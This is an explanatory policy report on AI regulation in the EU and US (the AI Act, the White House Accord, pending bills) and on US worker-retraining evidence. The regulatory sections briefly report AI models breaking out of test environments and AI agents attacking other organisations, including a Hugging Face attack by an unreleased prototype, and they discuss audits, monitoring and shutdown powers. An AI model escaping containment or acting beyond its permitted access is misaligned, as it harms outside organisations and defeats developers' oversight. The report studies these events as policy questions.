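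The exemption may also protect too little research. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who post models on sites such as GitHub or Hugging Face alongside their papers could be liable under the Act. The Act could then impose legal duties on a university researcher for sharing a harmless model but leave a company free to run a dangerous test in private.

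### The Digital Omnibus

The EU has already amended the Act once, through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026. The amendment postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, which are AI products for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit and medical devices, but did not change the timetable for general-purpose models. The new dates are in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

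| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material (added by the Omnibus) |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for most high-risk systems (originally August 2026) |
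| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products (originally August 2027) |

The Commission said that consultations in 2025 had revealed practical problems in applying the Act. The technical standards that companies would use to prove compliance were not ready, and neither were the bodies that would check it. The delay is reasonable because a company cannot easily follow a rule whose details do not exist yet, but the public will wait up to 16 months longer for protection.

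The Omnibus also made the AI Office responsible for supervising AI products whose maker developed the underlying model, as well as AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. Christoph warned before the law passed that this would strain an office already short of staff.

### Do the rules cost Europe innovation?

In July 2025 more than 45 companies, including Airbus, the chip-machine maker ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone the Act for two years. According to The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025), they said that the rules for powerful models were unclear and threatened innovation, and that the Code went further than the law. The Commission refused to pause.

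The companies predicted a cost but had not measured one. Mistral and the German image-model developer Black Forest Labs signed the letter and then the Code, Mistral within a month. They evidently preferred the Code to proving compliance some other way, which suggests that its burden was bearable but gives little indication of its size. Europe's lag behind American AI companies is also poor evidence of a cost, because it began before the model rules applied.

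The rules could still do harm that is hard to see, for example if a European start-up kept a model small to stay below 10^25 operations. If the threshold discouraged developers, researchers would find more models than expected just under it, as reported incomes sometimes cluster just below a tax threshold. They could also check whether developers release the same model later in Europe than elsewhere, though a delay might have other causes, such as privacy law.

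### Are the rules too weak?

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that only about 35 people at the AI Office work on enforcement. She wants them to focus on the few companies that build the most capable models. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

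Few figures on compliance are available. Most developers of the most advanced models have signed the Code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, but signing does not show that they comply. The figure of more than 30 companies without a training-data summary is better evidence, because the duty was a year old and anyone can check whether a company has published one. It cannot be turned into a compliance rate, since the Commission did not say how many companies had complied. Some of the 30 may also sell only older models, for which the deadline is August 2027. The public knows far less about whether developers evaluate their models well, because most of that evidence goes only to the AI Office.

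Nobody has shown that the rules have prevented any harm. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the Code, and its safety duties had applied for almost a year when their agents attacked other organisations. So the rules did not stop companies from losing control of their models, though there might have been more such incidents without them. Comparing the signatories with Meta, the obvious choice, would not settle whether the rules prevented any incidents, because the Act places the same legal duties on every large developer that sells in the EU.

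## Voluntary promises and proposed regulators in Washington

The United States has no federal law like the EU's AI Act, although most of the leading AI companies are American. President Joe Biden in 2023 and President Donald Trump in September 2026 asked the companies for promises instead. It is too early to judge the 2026 promises, but researchers have scored the companies on the earlier ones.

### The 2023 commitments

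In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to:

- test their models for dangerous abilities, using both their own staff and outsiders
- share information about risks with each other and with governments
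- protect unreleased model weights from theft
- reward outsiders who find security flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
- report publicly on what their models can do and where they fail
- study the risks AI poses to society
- build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer

The companies said they would keep these promises until regulations covered the same issues. Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but the promises stayed in place.

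### How well the companies kept them

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers each scored every company on every question, working separately, and the whole team settled disagreements.

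The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the company scores it reports average 17%.) Companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, because they had let a federal testing body examine their models.

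A company scored zero whenever the researchers found no public evidence that it had kept a commitment, so the scores do not show that companies broke nearly half of their promises. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish information. The rule lowered scores for weight security most, because companies have good reasons not to describe their defences. The scoring was lenient elsewhere. Companies that make no audio or image models got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, and Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms hides child abuse from investigators.

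The study also can't show whether the promises changed what companies did, because the researchers did not score the companies as they were before July 2023, or score developers that never signed, such as xAI. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, but Wang and colleagues think this is probably because the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Every company published its models' capabilities, which it would probably have done anyway to sell the models.

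The White House never set up a way to monitor the commitments or report publicly on companies' progress. Even willing companies may have been unsure what they had agreed to. The two scorers disagreed on about a quarter of their 480 judgements, partly because the wording was vague. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would prove that a company had met them, and that companies report their progress after six months.

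### The federal testing centre

The government also evaluates advanced models itself, through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests their abilities and security. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on safety research and testing, according to Wccftech's *Sovereign AI Plays Officially Arrive*. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to share early versions of their models for evaluations led by CAISI, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

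CAISI gets about $10 million a year, roughly a ninth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. Unlike the EU's AI Office, it cannot make a company hand over anything. Congress has not written the centre into law. A draft bill from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have done so and had the Commerce Secretary appoint its director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Until Congress passes something similar, an administration could close CAISI without congressional approval.

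The Trump administration paid little attention to the dangers of AI until April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skills. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the lawyer Charlie Bullock describes a "remarkable shift" in officials' statements after the announcement. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit frontier models for government review before release. The review lasts 30 days, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

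A voluntary government review delayed the wide release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, though no law required the company to wait. When OpenAI told the government about its plans for the model, officials asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI agreed, though Sam Altman called this "bad news" on social media, and it released the model widely only after the administration approved in July, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. OpenAI had reason to cooperate, because the federal government is a large customer and has many other ways to put pressure on a company.

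But the public cannot see how officials decide, so nobody outside can tell whether a model passed a demanding test or its developer negotiated well. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the White House met the leading companies in August and agreed a more detailed review framework, which it kept private. Smaller AI companies were unhappy that they could not see the rules their larger rivals had discussed with officials. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework. A group of senators wrote in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026) that a rigorous and predictable review needs a law.

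A review before release also misses much of the danger. For instance, the government's reviewers would never have seen the unreleased prototype in the Hugging Face attack.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI.) OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which quotes most of the text, each company agreed to four layers of protection:

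- controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that stop them hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common safety standards. Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed in 2023, are not among the six, though Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI.

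The Accord had no deadlines at first. On 3 December the White House met the companies and announced several, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have a board committee meet to review its compliance. The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before the companies have agreed the minimum standards.

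Each company chooses its own auditor. The Accord does not create a common auditor or a single way of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviewed a similar OpenAI proposal for federal law, pointed out that outside audits and severe-risk evaluations depend on methods that do not yet exist. Without an agreed method, an auditor that a company pays and can replace has room to be lenient. Financial auditors face the same temptation, but accounting standards and legal liability limit it.

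The Accord's four layers also don't specifically cover protecting model weights from theft, the area where companies scored lowest on the 2023 commitments. Meta and Nvidia, two of the six signatories, had scored zero on it in the academic study.

### What happens if a company does not comply

The Accord sets no penalty and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A company that hires no auditor by 31 December will face embarrassment and the president's displeasure, but it won't have broken a law. A company whose auditor finds serious faults may avoid even the embarrassment, because the auditor reports to the company's own board and nothing in the four layers requires the findings to be published.

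The government could still punish a company in other ways, for example by withholding contracts. This pressure depends on what officials want at the time, which isn't always more safety. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in 2026 after the company resisted demands to loosen its safeguards on military use, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*.

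State courts may be the stronger check. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the company misled the public about how carefully it tested its models. If a signatory falsely claimed to have met the Accord's standards, a state attorney general could bring a similar case. That gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to say as little as possible about how they are doing so.

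### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three substantial proposals for regulating frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They differ mainly in who inspects the models and whether developers need permission to release them.

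| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Regulator | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Commerce Department, including CAISI |
| Approval before release | Not required | Required for advanced models | Models must meet federal safety standards; the Commerce Secretary can block release |
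| Inspectors | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Liability to third parties | None reported | None reported | Developers liable for unintended actions by their models |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest and least prescriptive of the three. Trahan introduced it in July with Jay Obernolte, a Republican, after an earlier draft that covered many other AI topics. That version would have created an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would license the organisations that inspect the companies. The commerce secretary could have suspended work on a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and companies that disobeyed would have faced civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios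 floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

The July version also defined a critical safety incident more broadly than California does. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) lists "loss of control" as an incident by itself, while California counts it only if someone dies or is injured. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack under the federal definition.

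By contrast, the AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have covered that attack. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut off its most powerful systems. But it applies only to systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

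The administration already decides in effect when some models can go on sale, as it did with GPT-5.6. The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December, would turn this informal practice into law by requiring developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. In principle, developers could then know the rules in advance and challenge a refusal, but a slow regulator could also delay harmless models.

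The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Government staff would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use as well as before release, so the bill would cover models that are never sold. CAISI could limit how fast a company increases its models' abilities and require a set level of human oversight over AI research. Hashim and colleagues say these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without people. Making developers liable to third parties would also shift more of the cost of an accident to the company.

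The liability rule would have applied directly to Hugging Face's case. If the final text holds developers liable for unintended actions as such, Hugging Face would not have to show that OpenAI had been careless. If the text also requires proof of negligence, the rule would add less to existing law.

### Should federal law override state law?

The treatment of state law has changed more than any other part of the debate. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revision of 19 November would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does, according to Broadband Breakfast's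 *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Technology companies prefer a single national rule because complying with different state laws is expensive. The trade group CCIA estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue its economist expects from faster use of AI, so the figure depends almost entirely on his assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate also covers AI laws of every kind, including those on hiring and chatbots, so it is of little use for judging the cost of three state laws that apply to a handful of frontier developers.

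The FRONTIER Act came from a June draft called the Great American AI Act. In July, Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework proposed so far, but that it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. A federal law with weak duties could leave people less protected than before if it cancelled stronger duties in California, New York and Illinois. If Congress keeps the stronger state laws, a weak federal law would at worst add paperwork.

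### Can any of them pass?

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. They will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster, so four Republican senators would have to agree. Overriding a Trump veto would take about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Trump has called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", but the Accord he signed states that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

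Even popular bills move slowly. The June draft was so broad that it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, and its drafters split it into 11 bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the House Science Committee approved its share in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process". If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act at the start of January 2027, the government would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt dangerous models, but most other measures would not take effect until July 2028, 18 months later.

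The companies disagree about what they would accept. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reported that in October, two weeks after signing the Accord, Anthropic was circulating a draft federal bill that critics found much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Then on 30 November, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, that evaluators should work inside companies, and that a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. His proposal is close to the SAFE AI Act. What Anthropic's lobbyists ask for when Congress starts amending bills will show whether the company backs it.

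### The proposal to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence. Their summary defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that could dominate people, for example by overthrowing the government. Casar argues that slowing development isn't enough and that no company should build a system too powerful for people to control.

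The definition would be difficult to apply because today's models already exceed most people at mathematics and programming but make mistakes with images that a child would avoid. A strict court might find that existing products break the law, while a lenient one might find no violation until a model matches people at everything. Amodei objects that a pause would let authoritarian governments build the technology first. An American law can't prevent that without agreements with other countries.

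### Promises compared with law

Speed is the strongest argument for voluntary commitments. The Accord calls for companies to hire outside auditors three months after signing, while the audits that Illinois requires by law don't start until 2028. A company can also change its tests as soon as a new danger appears, without waiting for a legislature to amend a statute. But these advantages depend on companies keeping their promises, and OpenAI's pledge of computing power for its Superalignment team shows that a specific, public promise can fail within a year.

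Companies did well on the 2023 promises that also helped them sell their products, such as reporting what their models can do. They did much worse on securing model weights and sharing information with the government, which cost money or limit companies' freedom and mainly protect other people. Secrecy explains some of the low security scores, but voluntary commitments seem to work worst for the precautions that companies have least reason to take by themselves.

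Verification is harder to secure than enforcement. SB 53 lets California fine a company but doesn't give the state an inspector. The Accord gives companies auditors, without any fines. Under both, outsiders depend on what a company chooses to reveal. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits for all frontier developers, says in the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that oversight gets harder as models improve because "it's getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing".

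Legal powers have produced information that promises have not. California's investigation, for example, revealed losses of control that OpenAI had not made public. But the state complained that its subpoenas yielded little, which suggests that a regulator also needs technical staff and the right to enter a company. CAISI would need many times its present budget to do that job at six or more companies.

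The Accord could become more useful if the companies published their auditors' names, the questions the auditors asked and the faults they found. Researchers could then compare each company's losses of control before and after the audits began, although better monitoring would at first increase the number recorded. If the companies publish nothing by February 2027, the public will know less about these promises than Wang and colleagues could find out about the previous set.

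## General job training for the unemployed in the United States since 1962

The federal government has paid for retraining since 1962, when fear of automation led President John F. Kennedy to sign the Manpower Development and Training Act. The act aimed to help people who could not find work because they lacked "the skills required by our constantly changing economy", according to *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining* (2025) by Julian Jacobs, who studies retraining at the University of Oxford and works on AI policy at Google DeepMind. Between 1963 and 1972 the programme trained 1.9 million people. Men usually learned to be machinists, car mechanics or welders, and women learned clerical work.

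That was about 190,000 people a year. The government issues roughly the same number of training vouchers today, although the labour force has more than doubled.

### Five laws

Congress has replaced the 1962 Act four times. The table draws on the history in Jacobs' *AI & the Retraining Challenge*.

| Law | Whom it mainly served | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Manpower Development and Training Act, 1962 | Workers whose skills were out of date | First federal training on a large scale |
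| Comprehensive Employment and Training Act (CETA), 1973 | People on low incomes, the long-term unemployed, students | Subsidised jobs in public agencies and non-profits; cities and states took over many decisions |
| Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA), 1982 | Almost entirely poor or disadvantaged people | Councils with local employers supervised the training, mostly basic skills and short entry-level courses |
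| Workforce Investment Act (WIA), 1998 | Anyone, with priority for people on low incomes | Accounts that let people choose their own course, after more general help |
| Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), 2014 | Anyone, with priority for people on low incomes | People could go straight into training; more outside evaluation |

Job training programs have alternated between helping workers displaced by new machines and helping the poor. WIOA tries to do both, but most of its participants have low incomes. An accountant who loses her job to AI would apply to a system built largely for people with little work experience.

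Control has moved steadily from the federal government to states and local boards, so the training varies widely. In the early years of WIA, 47% of participants took classroom courses, but the share ranged from 14% in one state to 96% in another. The Trump administration has proposed merging WIOA's programmes into a single fund called Make America Skilled Again, which could cut the budget and put much of what remains into apprenticeships.

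### Getting a training voucher

Suppose a woman loses her job in a call centre. She goes to an American Job Center, one of a national network of offices, where staff check whether she qualifies for WIOA's Dislocated Worker stream. That stream is for people who have lost a job, received notice, or worked somewhere that has had a mass layoff. The other main stream, for adults in general, gives priority to people on low incomes or public benefits. She takes maths and reading tests, and a counsellor goes through the local job market with her.

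An unemployed worker can get help with job hunting at once, but she can get training only after a counsellor assesses her and agrees that she needs it. She then chooses a course and pays for it with a voucher. The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) supports about 75,000 courses from some 7,000 providers, and the websites that list them give little information for comparing them.

Estimates of the share of people who receive training differ because they count different groups. About 500,000 people a year take part in the two main streams, and about 200,000 of them, or two in five, get training vouchers. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) puts the share at about 5% because it counts everyone the system helps, including the millions who only get help looking for a job. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey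 and colleagues, 2025) reports figures consistent with the lower share, with about 1.67 million spells of training between 2012 and 2023 and more than 29 million people in the job-search programme.

The training vouchers cost about $500 million a year, or $2,500 each. That buys a short course, and short courses tend to lead to low-paid work. About 40% of trainees prepare for low-wage support jobs, such as nursing assistant, and the most common of these jobs pay less than $25,000 a year. Employers want these workers, but the jobs offer little chance of promotion.

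The vouchers are a small part of adult education. Community colleges receive roughly $25 billion in public money for workforce programmes and serve around 8 million people a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Can America retrain workers before AI leaves them behind?*. Leung and Pei (2023), economists at Cornell University, point out that most evidence on retraining the unemployed comes from government programmes, which are one narrow way to learn a skill. In Ohio, nearly 88,000 people who lost jobs in the 2000s and early 2010s later enrolled in public colleges, while 27,000 trained through WIA. Poor results from the vouchers therefore don't mean that laid-off workers should avoid college.

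About 70% of WIOA participants have a job six months after leaving the program, and the same share have one after a year. These are the figures officials are most likely to quote, but they have no comparison group.

### The JTPA trial

Federal training ran for more than two decades before anyone tested the main programme in a large randomised trial. Researchers instead compared trainees with other people who had similar recorded characteristics. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde checked this method against a randomised trial and found that it often gave the wrong answer. Mueser and Troske (2021) describe the long debate that followed, in which critics of randomised trials argued that the trials were of limited use to policymakers.

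The government set up the National JTPA Study in 1987. It ran until 1992 in 16 places and used a lottery to decide which of more than 20,000 applicants could enter the programme. Summaries of the result disagree. Jacobs writes that participants saw no statistically significant improvement in employment or earnings, and that any gains were generally short-lived.

The evaluators' own results, reported separately for adults and young people, were a little better. Over 30 months, adult women who won the lottery earned about $1,200 more than those who lost, or roughly 10%. Adult men who won earned about $1,000 more, or 5%. Young people who had left school gained nothing that the evaluators could distinguish from chance. When the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, followed the same applicants for longer, it found no significant difference after five years.

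JTPA produced small gains for adults, but they faded. Some people who lost the lottery found other courses, which would make the programme look weaker than it was.

### The WIA trial

Congress wanted a similar trial of WIA by 2005. The Bush administration missed the deadline and awarded the contract only as it prepared to leave office, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Federal Job Training Fails Again*. Heritage is a conservative think tank that opposes much federal job training, but the delay was a real problem, because evaluators expected to publish the 30-month results in 2017, three years after Congress had replaced WIA.

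The trial randomly assigned people who came to job centres to three groups. The first could use only basic services, such as job listings. The second could also get one-to-one counselling, and the third could get training as well. Comparing the first two groups shows what counselling adds, and comparing the last two shows what training adds.

Counselling raised employment and earnings, but offering training as well did not raise them further for either of the two main streams in the 30 months after people enrolled. This trial is the most relevant to laid-off workers because it included the Dislocated Worker stream, whereas JTPA's applicants were poor.

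The result for training is less certain than it looks. Many people in the third group never took a course, and some in the second found one by other means. If the offer raised the share of people in training by ten percentage points, and training raised earnings by $2,000, the average gap between the two groups would be only $200, which even a large trial could easily miss. Thirty months may also be too short to show the full effect, because people in training start their next job later.

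Nonrandomized studies also suggest that displaced workers gain less than others. In two states, economists compared the earnings of WIA participants with those of similar people over three years. Participants in the adult stream earned more than their comparison group. Those in the Dislocated Worker stream earned less for all three years in one state, while in the other they earned less at first and slightly more later. One possible reason is that a worker who spent 15 years in one trade has more to lose by starting again than someone who has never held a steady job.

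### A review of 56 trials

In August 2026, Anthropic published the widest recent review of the trials, *An Evidence Review of Worker Retraining*, by David Roodman, an independent researcher, and Maxim Massenkoff, an economist at the company. It pools the results of 56 randomised US studies in a meta-analysis to estimate an average effect, and also considers European trials. Claude extracted the details and results from the studies.

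Anthropic has an interest in the subject because its products may displace some of these workers. A finding that retraining works well would have been convenient for the company, but the review found that it does not.

The trials covered stand-alone programmes that lasted six months on average and trained people as nursing aides, IT support technicians or welders, according to Work Shift. Most participants were young or had low incomes. The review left out apprenticeships, community colleges and vocational courses in high schools.

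Anthropic says that training programmes raise employment by two to three percentage points and earnings by about $1,000 a year, on average, for each person offered a place. Work Shift gives about two points and $800. A breakdown by year in The Stochastic Parrot's *The Programs That Work Screen Out Four in Five Applicants* (2026) probably explains the difference, although an AI system writes that site's articles. It reports that programmes consisting mainly of training raised employment by 2.8 points in the second year and 1.7 points in the third to fifth years, which round to Anthropic's "two to three points". The average over the four years is (2.8 + 3 × 1.7) ÷ 4, or just under 2.0, which matches Work Shift's figure. The earnings figures may differ for the same reason, since an average over more years would be lower if the gain faded.

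The earnings gain is about what one would expect from the employment gain alone. If 2.5 more people in every 100 have a job and average earnings across all 100 rise by $1,000, each extra worker would have to earn $40,000 a year to account for the whole gain. Few nursing aides earn that much, so some trainees who would have found work anyway must have earned more too, but a large rise in pay for all trainees is unlikely.

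The programmes cost about $13,000 per person, five times the average WIOA voucher of $2,500, which excludes the time of job-centre staff. The government recovers more than half of the $13,000 through extra tax and lower benefit payments, and the programmes roughly break even overall. For example, if training adds $14,000 to a person's lifetime earnings and the government recovers $7,000, the trainee keeps $7,000 and taxpayers bear the remaining $6,000 of the cost. These figures make average job training a reasonable way to help people on low incomes, even though it is a weak way to create employment.

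That break-even result depends on how long the gains last. The Stochastic Parrot estimates the lifetime gain at $14,146 after discounting, which counts future money as worth less than money now. At a 3% discount rate, a steady gain of $1,000 a year would take about 19 years to reach that total. The employment effect had already shrunk by the third year, so the break-even result is best read as the optimistic end of what the trials support.

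Other researchers have reached a similar average. *The Effectiveness of Adult Retraining* (2022), a review for the Inter-American Development Bank, found that 40 programmes for unemployed workers raised the chance of having a job by an average of 2.6 percentage points. The review wasn't limited to American trials or to lotteries, so the agreement is reassuring.

An average can still hide large differences. Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026), in *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, used the tax records of all American adults from 1999 to 2025 to predict what trainees would have earned without training, and checked their method against 37 randomised trials. They found that even a single programme had very different effects in different places and years. One well-run centre can therefore do much better than the national figures, and a government can't assume that a copy of it will. (Raj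 Chetty, who led the study, also runs an organisation that uses its methods to choose training programmes to invest in.)

### What training a million people would achieve

If the government offered training places to one million displaced workers and got the review's average results, it would spend $13 billion, or $13,000 per worker. That is 26 times what it now spends on vouchers each year.

| | Second year | Third to fifth years |
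|---|---|---|
| Rise in employment | 2.8 points | 1.7 points |
| Extra people in work | 28,000 | 17,000 |
| Cost per extra person in work | $464,000 | $765,000 |
| The same, if the government recovers half | $232,000 | $382,000 |

These figures understate the value of training because they charge the whole cost to a single year, while an extra job can last for several. Adding up the second to fifth years gives 79,000 extra years of work, at about $165,000 each before subtracting any money the government recovers. The table also omits the higher pay that many trainees earn in jobs they would have found anyway.

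However, the table also assumes that no trainee takes a job another applicant would have got, which is unlikely when a million trainees are competing for the same entry-level openings.

The AI forecasts involve more than a million people, and the Goldman Sachs estimate, for instance, comes to around 10 million jobs over a decade. Retraining that many workers would cost $130 billion and put 170,000 to 280,000 more people in work. In a labour force of about 170 million, that would lower the unemployment rate by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. Roodman and Massenkoff likewise conclude that the effects "would not leave a dent in a persistently high unemployment rate".

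They also warn that the programmes were not designed for skilled professionals, who may need years of retraining to regain their old incomes. The trials cannot show how a 50-year-old claims manager would do in a six-month course, since few people like him took part. If his training cost more and he had more to lose, his result could be worse than average, but he might also finish courses that others drop out of.

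The review does not recommend abandoning retraining. A few programmes, each built with employers in a single industry, did several times better than the average, though attempts to copy them have often failed. Roodman and Massenkoff want governments and donors to quickly expand a leading programme for a specific group of workers and measure the results rigorously. Anthropic has a fund for research on such questions.

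### Do people leave exposed jobs with better pay?

None of the trials tested whether training helps people whose work AI can do. Two recent studies come closer to testing this, both using the records on WIOA participants that states send to the Department of Labor.

Hyman and colleagues began with the 1.67 million spells of training. They rated each trainee's old job by how much of it AI could do, using a 2018 scale for machine learning in general and a 2024 scale for language models. Then they matched each trainee with a similar person from the same year who had received only help with job hunting, and compared how their earnings changed.

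Trainees from highly exposed occupations gained about $1,470 a quarter compared with their matches. That is nearly $5,900 a year, or about 15% of what the average trainee had earned before. Trainees from less exposed occupations gained more. Exposed workers who aimed for another AI-intensive job gained about $1,040 a quarter, 29% less than those who chose more general training. In the National Bureau of Economic Research version of the paper, Hyman and colleagues credit the gains mainly to people moving into less exposed occupations.

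The study classed between 25% and 40% of occupations as "AI retrainable", meaning that workers who left them for more AI-intensive work got higher pay.

An annual gain of $5,900 is about six times the average in the randomised trials, and much of the difference probably comes from the study's method. The study included only people with earnings in all six quarters it examined, three before the programme and three after, so it left out everyone who trained and stayed unemployed. It therefore could not measure whether training helps people find a job. Only 22% of the training records had full occupation codes, and the final sample was 108,215 spells, about 6% of the total. Hyman and colleagues checked that people with missing codes resembled the others, which partly addresses this problem.

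The larger doubt is about who gets training. Hyman and colleagues argue that entry is partly a matter of luck because it depends on a counsellor's decision. But a good counsellor will approve the applicants who seem most likely to finish the course, and those people would probably have earned more anyway. The matching can correct for age, education and past pay, but not for determination. Chetty and colleagues found that comparisons without a lottery can come close to the results of randomized trials, with errors 60% smaller than those of older statistical methods. They used long work histories from tax records, whereas Hyman and colleagues had earnings for three earlier calendar quarters.

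The WIA trial also compared training with lesser help, assigning people by lottery, and found no gain from training. Timing may explain some of the difference. The WIA trial enrolled people soon after the 2008 recession, while Hyman and colleagues found that the gains came mostly from the most recent years, when employers were short of workers. Hyman and colleagues suggest that a certificate helps a job seeker most when firms have to consider people they would normally pass over.

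If that is right, retraining will help least when people most want it, in a slump where AI has made hiring scarce. But a review of more than 200 evaluations, which Hyman and colleagues cite, suggests that such programmes work better when jobs are scarce.

The study also provides little evidence about people displaced by AI. The data end in 2023, and the participants had lost their jobs for various reasons, as co-author Karen Ni explained in Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?* (2025). A high exposure score means only that AI could do much of the work. In the earlier years, the jobs with high scores were mostly routine office jobs that ordinary software was already changing.

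### An index of escape from automation

Jacobs and Canedy asked whether WIOA moves people into work that machines are less likely to take over. They used about 23 million records of people who had completed the programme between 2017 and 2023, most of whom had received only help with job hunting. For each person they calculated a score, the Retrainability Index, from three changes between the old job and the new one:

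Index = 0.5 × change in pay + 0.25 × shift away from routine mental tasks + 0.25 × shift away from routine manual tasks

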